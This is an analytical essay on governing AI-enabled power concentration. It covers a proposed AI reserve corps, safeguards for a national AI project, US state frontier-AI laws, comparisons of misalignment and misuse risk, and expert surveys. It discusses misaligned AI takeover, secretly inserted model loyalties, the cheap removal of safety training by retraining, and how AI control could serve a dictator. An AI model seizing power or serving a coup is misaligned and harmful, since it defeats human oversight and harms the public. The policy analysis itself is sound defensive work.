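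LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. Members would keep their normal jobs, but the government would vet and clear them in advance and could call them up for up to 130 days a year. They would train with federal agencies, perhaps twice a year, because former officials warned that civilians from different employers tend to be confused about who is in charge. A cheaper option is a "zero-hour" contract, under which an expert with a clearance waits on call. Clearing one person costs the government more than $5,000, so clearing a reserve of 500 would cost more than $2.5 million, which is very little compared with the damage a crisis could do.

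Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. Many experts own shares in AI companies and would not sell them for a few weeks of public service. A company whose model had caused the crisis would want its own staff on the response team to limit the damage to its reputation. LawAI suggests keeping people with conflicts away from certain information and decisions. This might exclude the people who know the model best, so the government should recruit people who understand each developer's systems but work elsewhere.

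The choice of agency affects the corps's independence. Basing it in the White House would attract good people, but LawAI notes that programmes there are vulnerable when priorities change. The Department of Homeland Security has experience with emergencies, but researchers at frontier developers said they would be less willing to join a programme it ran. Whichever agency runs it, the corps would work for the executive branch, so it would be of little use if the president caused the crisis. Congress could address this by letting its committees, and perhaps courts, call on some of the reservists.

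### Conditions for a single national project

Independent experts would be most needed if the government merged the leading developers into one national project. Outsiders would have no comparable AI, so the project would have to audit itself with its own AI, which might share the secret loyalty the audit was meant to detect. Every ministry and military command would also depend on the same systems, with the same flaws.

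Forethought sets out how to make such a project less dangerous:

- The government works with private companies instead of taking them over, and several organisations can sell access to the models.
- Legislative committees and courts oversee the project, ideally together with allied countries.
- Formal rules forbid using the AI for the political gain of a person or party, and require the project to share its capabilities.
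- No official in the project can make major decisions alone.

Allies have shared such control before. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. But the two governments kept the agreement secret, so their legislatures had no say.

Forethought's later proposals add outside audits, oversight that still works when information is classified, and a sunset clause. The clause ends the project's legal authority on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so a leader would have to win a vote to continue the project. The usual period of several years would be far too long during an intelligence explosion, when a few months might decide the outcome. Auditors should also keep copies of models that separate companies trained before the merger. These would be weaker than the project's own models,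 but nobody in the project could have tampered with them.

These conditions need to be ready in advance, because a government would probably create a national project during a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever plan already exists. A 1946 law put the Manhattan Project under civilian control, but only after the United States had used the bombs and many of the scientists had campaigned for the change.

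### What California, New York and Illinois require

So far, the most detailed American laws on frontier AI come from three states. They apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
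| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risks from a company's internal use of its models | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | Usually every three months |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from January 2028 |

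The frameworks describe how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the company must follow what it has published. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough. Illinois went further and became the first state to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the audit's result, and they can see unredacted documents.

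However, the auditors check whether a company meets the law's requirements and follows its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. A company whose framework promises little could pass easily. The fines are also small for companies of this size. In New York and Illinois, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover.

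None of the three laws deals directly with concentrated power. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that New York uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, and Illinois uses it too. The definition covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A bloodless coup or a gradual takeover of government agencies might not count.

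The rules on incidents leave a similar gap. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), theft or unauthorised alteration of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A company that discovered a secret loyalty in its model before anyone got hurt might not have to report it under this rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. It requires developers to disclose their owners, but a publicly traded company has to list only those with a stake of 50% or more.

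All three laws also exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. This is understandable, because states have little power to regulate federal agencies, but it means that only Congress can set binding rules for how a president uses AI.

Congress might instead weaken the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one such proposal in the House. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models. That power, which none of these three state laws grants, could prevent a disaster. An administration could also use it to punish a developer that had refused a demand, unless the law set out public criteria and let the developer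 appeal quickly to a court.

### Could a determined leader remove the safeguards?

A leader who wants to seize power will try to remove whatever stands in the way. They could rescind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dismiss the officials who must approve operations, and appoint a friendlier head of the reserve corps. Safeguards are not worth their drawbacks if they constrain only leaders who would have behaved well anyway.

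Forethought replies that some of these measures take more than one party to remove. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, a president cannot repeal a state law, and a statute stays in force until the legislature changes it. Taking information away from legislators or allies would also give them a reason to resist.

Contracts are a limited safeguard because a government can change suppliers, as the Pentagon did when it quickly switched from Anthropic to OpenAI. Terms of service restrain a government only if every capable supplier insists on similar ones. Statutes are stronger, but a leader whose party controls the legislature can change them.

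Other safeguards can be removed, but they still make a takeover slower or riskier. In South Korea, a delay of a few hours was enough for members of parliament to reach the building and vote. If a president needs a week to dismantle an approval rule, judges, officers and journalists have that week to respond. The delay helps much less if AI has already replaced most of the people who would respond.

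Leaders may also accept limits while they do not know who will benefit from them. A party in power today could be in opposition after the next election, facing an army of machines that obeys its rival. This argument for limits is strongest before anyone has such an army, because once a president commands one, the president's party has much more to lose by accepting limits.

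## How do these risks compare with misalignment?

Researchers, donors and governments cannot work on every danger at once, so they have to decide how much effort to put into preventing misalignment and how much into preventing wars, coups and other harms that aligned AI could still cause.

In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky puts misalignment first because none of the other issues would matter if misaligned AI defeated humanity. He thinks misalignment is likely unless people take specific steps to prevent it, and that those steps are far from straightforward. But he sees real hope of avoiding it, partly because the odds should improve as more people understand the danger.

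Preventing misalignment is also an unusually clear goal. Nobody can say with much confidence which digital minds should have rights or which uses of AI should come first. Karnofsky is confident only that AI should not defeat humanity and that good decision-makers should make the key decisions. It is hard to tell who they are, since rival developers each say they are helping the world by building transformative AI first. He suggests trusting those who will give up some of their own chance of leading to make everyone safer.

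He also worries that work on power imbalances could backfire. Persuading American officials that AI is important might lead to the reckless national project he fears. Other governments might copy that project and raise public money faster than the United States, so the United States might do better to leave research to private companies.

These are good reasons to be wary of helping a favoured country or company win, but weaker reasons to neglect rules that bind everyone, such as a limit on how many autonomous weapons one person can command. People can support such a rule without agreeing on who the good decision-makers are. Misalignment also makes the other issues irrelevant only if it comes first, and a war over AI could break out before anyone builds a system able to defeat humanity. Karnofsky calls his ranking "far from absolute".

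### Why solving alignment would not make a race safe

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI might kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- Misaligned AI takes over.
- People use aligned AI to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop a rival from building AGI.
- One disruption after another weakens societies until they collapse.
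- Competition leads people to hand control to aligned AI little by little, until nobody is steering.

Solving alignment would directly remove only the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. Aligned AI might help with the other risks, but people would still have to negotiate treaties, pass laws and resist the pressure to hand over control. The computer scientist David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that even AI aligned with particular people or groups could lead civilisation towards outcomes no one wants, such as growth for its own sake.

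Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call these dangers independent because they rest on different assumptions. Someone who thinks one of them is unrealistic still has little reason to dismiss the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five had a 5% chance of happening and that none affected the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Solving alignment would reduce it only to about 19%. In reality the dangers affect each other, since a race can make developers careless and governments quicker to fight.

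A country that won the race with aligned AI would therefore still be in danger, both when it won and afterwards. A later system might be misaligned, or a later government might misuse a system that its predecessor had used responsibly.

Racing would also make alignment harder. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of ability. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them.

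Supporters of racing reply that alignment researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI would also slow safety work. This is a serious point about technical research, but it applies much less to legislation, diplomacy and public debate, which take time however good the models are.

### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. If AI is aligned, which happens in the other 80% of cases, there is a 15% chance that people cause a catastrophe by misusing the power it gives them. Misuse then adds 12 percentage points (0.8 × 15%), for a total risk of 32%.

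| Change | Catastrophe from misalignment | Catastrophe from misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 12% | 32% |
| Halve the risk of misalignment | 10% | 13.5% | 23.5% |
| Halve the risk of misuse | 20% | 6% | 26% |
| Halve both | 10% | 6.75% | 16.75% |
| Halve the risk of misalignment in a way that raises the risk of misusing aligned AI from 15% to 25% | 10% | 22.5% | 32.5% |

Halving the risk of misalignment cuts the total risk from 32% to 23.5%. But the risk from misuse rises from 12% to 13.5%, because people have aligned AI to misuse in 90% of cases instead of 80%. Success with alignment therefore makes work on misuse slightly more valuable.

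The example assumes that AI is either aligned or causes a catastrophe, and that people can misuse only aligned AI. Real systems may be partly aligned, so that they are obedient enough to help with a coup but too unreliable to be safe. The example also leaves out catastrophes that involve neither a takeover by AI nor a deliberate seizure of power. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) includes such cases, among them wars and a gradual decay in which AI makes civilisation more fragile.

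Using the second and third rows to set priorities also assumes that the two risks are equally hard to halve and that the two catastrophes would be equally bad. If a catastrophe from misuse were more than a third worse than the other, halving the risk of misuse would do more good.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that today's models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, so an AI in power might live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Forethought accepts that future training, with more emphasis on economically useful work, could make models less nice. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, recalls that several people had compared human and AI takeover before and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better.

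An AI that seized power would probably be one whose training had gone wrong, and a person who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless, so neither the average AI nor the average person is quite the right basis for comparison. It seems reasonable to treat AI takeover and human takeover as about equally bad until someone finds a better way to compare them.

### Do some ways of aligning AI make misuse easier?

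The last row of the table shows that if an alignment method also helped people misuse AI, the total risk could be slightly higher than if nobody had done anything. With these numbers, halving the risk of misalignment stops being worthwhile once the risk of misusing aligned AI passes about 24%.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some current methods do have this side effect, because the methods that make AI reliable work for almost any purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Constitutional AI is similar, but another AI model compares the answers. A dictator could use either method to train a loyal servant. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

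In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as honesty or a tendency to seek power, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. The same technique can make a model more or less honest.

Each of these methods requires a different level of access to the model. Any customer can try to trick a model with a cleverly worded request. Retraining a model requires a copy of its weights or a retraining service provided by the developer, and a small amount of retraining can cheaply remove the model's tendency to avoid doing harm. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity. Developers have all of this access, as does anyone who steals the weights or can give the developers orders.

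An AI system that always follows its controllers' latest wishes is well suited to a long plot, because they can redirect it at every step. A system with fixed goals is harder to use this way, but its goals may gradually stop matching what people want, which brings back the danger of misalignment. Many safety researchers want AI that accepts correction, but anyone who can correct such a system can also put it to a new use.

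Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider robustness research a good candidate for reducing the trade-off. Its aim is to keep a model's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and against deliberate tricks, without giving anyone finer control over the model's goals. They also see promise in AI control, which means monitoring and restricting AI so that it cannot do serious harm even if it tries. Goals with a clear end point might help too, because they give a system less reason to gather power without limit. In principle, developers could also align AI with the interests of everyone it affects, but someone with enough access could retrain it afterwards.

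These methods do not fully solve the problem. Robustness would protect whatever goals a developer had chosen, including loyalty to its chief executive. AI control helps people get useful work out of a system they do not trust, and it would help a dictator do the same.

The size of the trade-off is also unknown. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examined only a few techniques, and they call the matter necessarily speculative. They do not recommend giving up on alignment, which could be worth pursuing even if it always made misuse somewhat easier. They want researchers who publish an alignment method to briefly assess how others might misuse it, and they want safety tests to consider misuse by developers and thieves as well as customers.

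### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses expert judgement rather than invented numbers. The study followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

For each risk they said they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they made practical, cost-effective efforts. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy.

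| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition | 16.6% | 7% |

If no new measures are taken, the estimates for the three risks are too close to rank. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 25% for power centralisation and from 12% to 22% for competition. The experts expected practical measures to help most against competition and least against power centralisation. One said that the organisations developing AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits, which makes their advantage hard to reverse by technical means.

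All the experts could also name the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, and power centralisation came second, at 23.5%. Misalignment was not in the top five.

The percentages are probably too high. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to join such a study. Even with practical measures, the experts' average for every one of the 24 risks was at least 5%, including exposure to toxic content, which seems very unlikely to cause a catastrophe on this scale within five years.

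The risks are also hard to compare because the categories do not match the dangers people usually have in mind. "Power centralisation" included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some experts may have been thinking of inequality rather than a coup. "Competition" meant a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. This overlaps with misalignment, and the definition does not specifically mention war. Each risk also had a different group of raters. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment, 80 in power centralisation and 68 in competition.

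The definition of catastrophe also gives a $100 billion financial loss the same weight as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which would be far worse. Two risks could therefore get the same score even if only one threatened humanity's future.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked a narrower question. Researchers were to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its long-term prospects, and to say how it had probably happened. Of the 135 researchers who received the survey, 75 replied, and on average they rated its five scenarios, which included misuse, about equally likely. The averages could be even because the researchers disagreed strongly, or because they did not know and spread their answers evenly. The two studies don't support treating misalignment as the only serious danger, but they also don't show that the other dangers are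 as large.

### When remedies conflict

Some remedies reduce one risk but increase another. Since no risk clearly outweighs all the others, it is risky to judge a remedy only by the problem it is meant to solve.

| Conflict | Remedy | Risk it reduces | Risk it can increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy against oversight | Keep research secret | Theft by rivals | Abuse that outsiders cannot see |
| Centralisation against competition | Merge developers into one project | Careless racing between companies | A takeover by whoever runs the project |
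| Wide access against misuse | Publish model weights | Dependence on a few companies | Attacks by criminals |
| State protection against state control | Let the state guard developers | Spying, theft and violence | Coercion by the state |

Secrecy and oversight may be the easiest to reconcile. A developer can hide how it trains a model while telling a court or legislature who uses the model and for what. International inspections are harder to reconcile with secrecy, because an inspector checking a country's compliance with an agreement may also learn its technical secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it a central research challenge to design inspections that reveal as little as possible beyond whether the country is complying.

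Publishing model weights is the hardest choice to correct, since nobody can recall them. Independent researchers can study a published model without asking its developer, and no single company can cut off everyone's access. But anyone can also remove its safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not know which effect would be larger for powerful models. Giving selected groups access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, at least avoids an irreversible mistake.

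Efforts to prevent misaligned AI can also give a government too much power. *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* warns that they could create tools for surveillance and control. For example, a government that monitored every large computing centre for dangerous training runs might also learn what its political opponents were using AI for. The monitors should therefore see only what they need to detect such runs, and answer to someone other than the head of government.

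### Measures that reduce several risks

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "uniform improvements" for measures that reduce the risk of either misalignment or misuse without increasing the risk of the other. Their examples include less intense competition, independent risk assessments before a model's release, and clear rules on who pays for harm caused by AI. Companies that rent out computing power could also check their customers' identities, which would make it harder to train a dangerous model unnoticed.

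They think such social measures rarely involve a trade-off, whereas more money for alignment research could make misuse easier if it went to the wrong methods. This is a good reason to spend more on institutions, but laws can do little once someone has released an AI able to overpower everyone. The assessments therefore have to happen early enough to prevent the release, and preferably before the developer uses the model widely inside the company.

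Some technical measures also help with several risks. The Delphi study's organisers note that one model can assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so protecting its weights or filtering dangerous requests can reduce all three risks. Audits for hidden goals may be especially useful, because they could reveal both goals that arose by accident and loyalties that someone inserted on purpose. AI that reliably obeyed the law would neither help with a coup nor seize power for itself.

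Stopping a few companies from gaining power through ordinary business requires competition law, protection for workers and public institutions that can say no to those companies. Technical measures will not stop them. The experts held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for dealing with the risks, but the leaders of these organisations would also be best placed to misuse AI. Courts, legislatures and independent auditors therefore need enough power to act when a government or developer does not.

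Being able to stop a dangerous project would help against nearly every risk discussed here. It would give researchers time to fix a misaligned model, auditors time to investigate a suspicious one, and governments time to negotiate. The power to stop projects, like the power to block unsafe models in the draft Senate bill, would need public criteria and a quick appeal to a court, so that a government could not use it to punish its critics.
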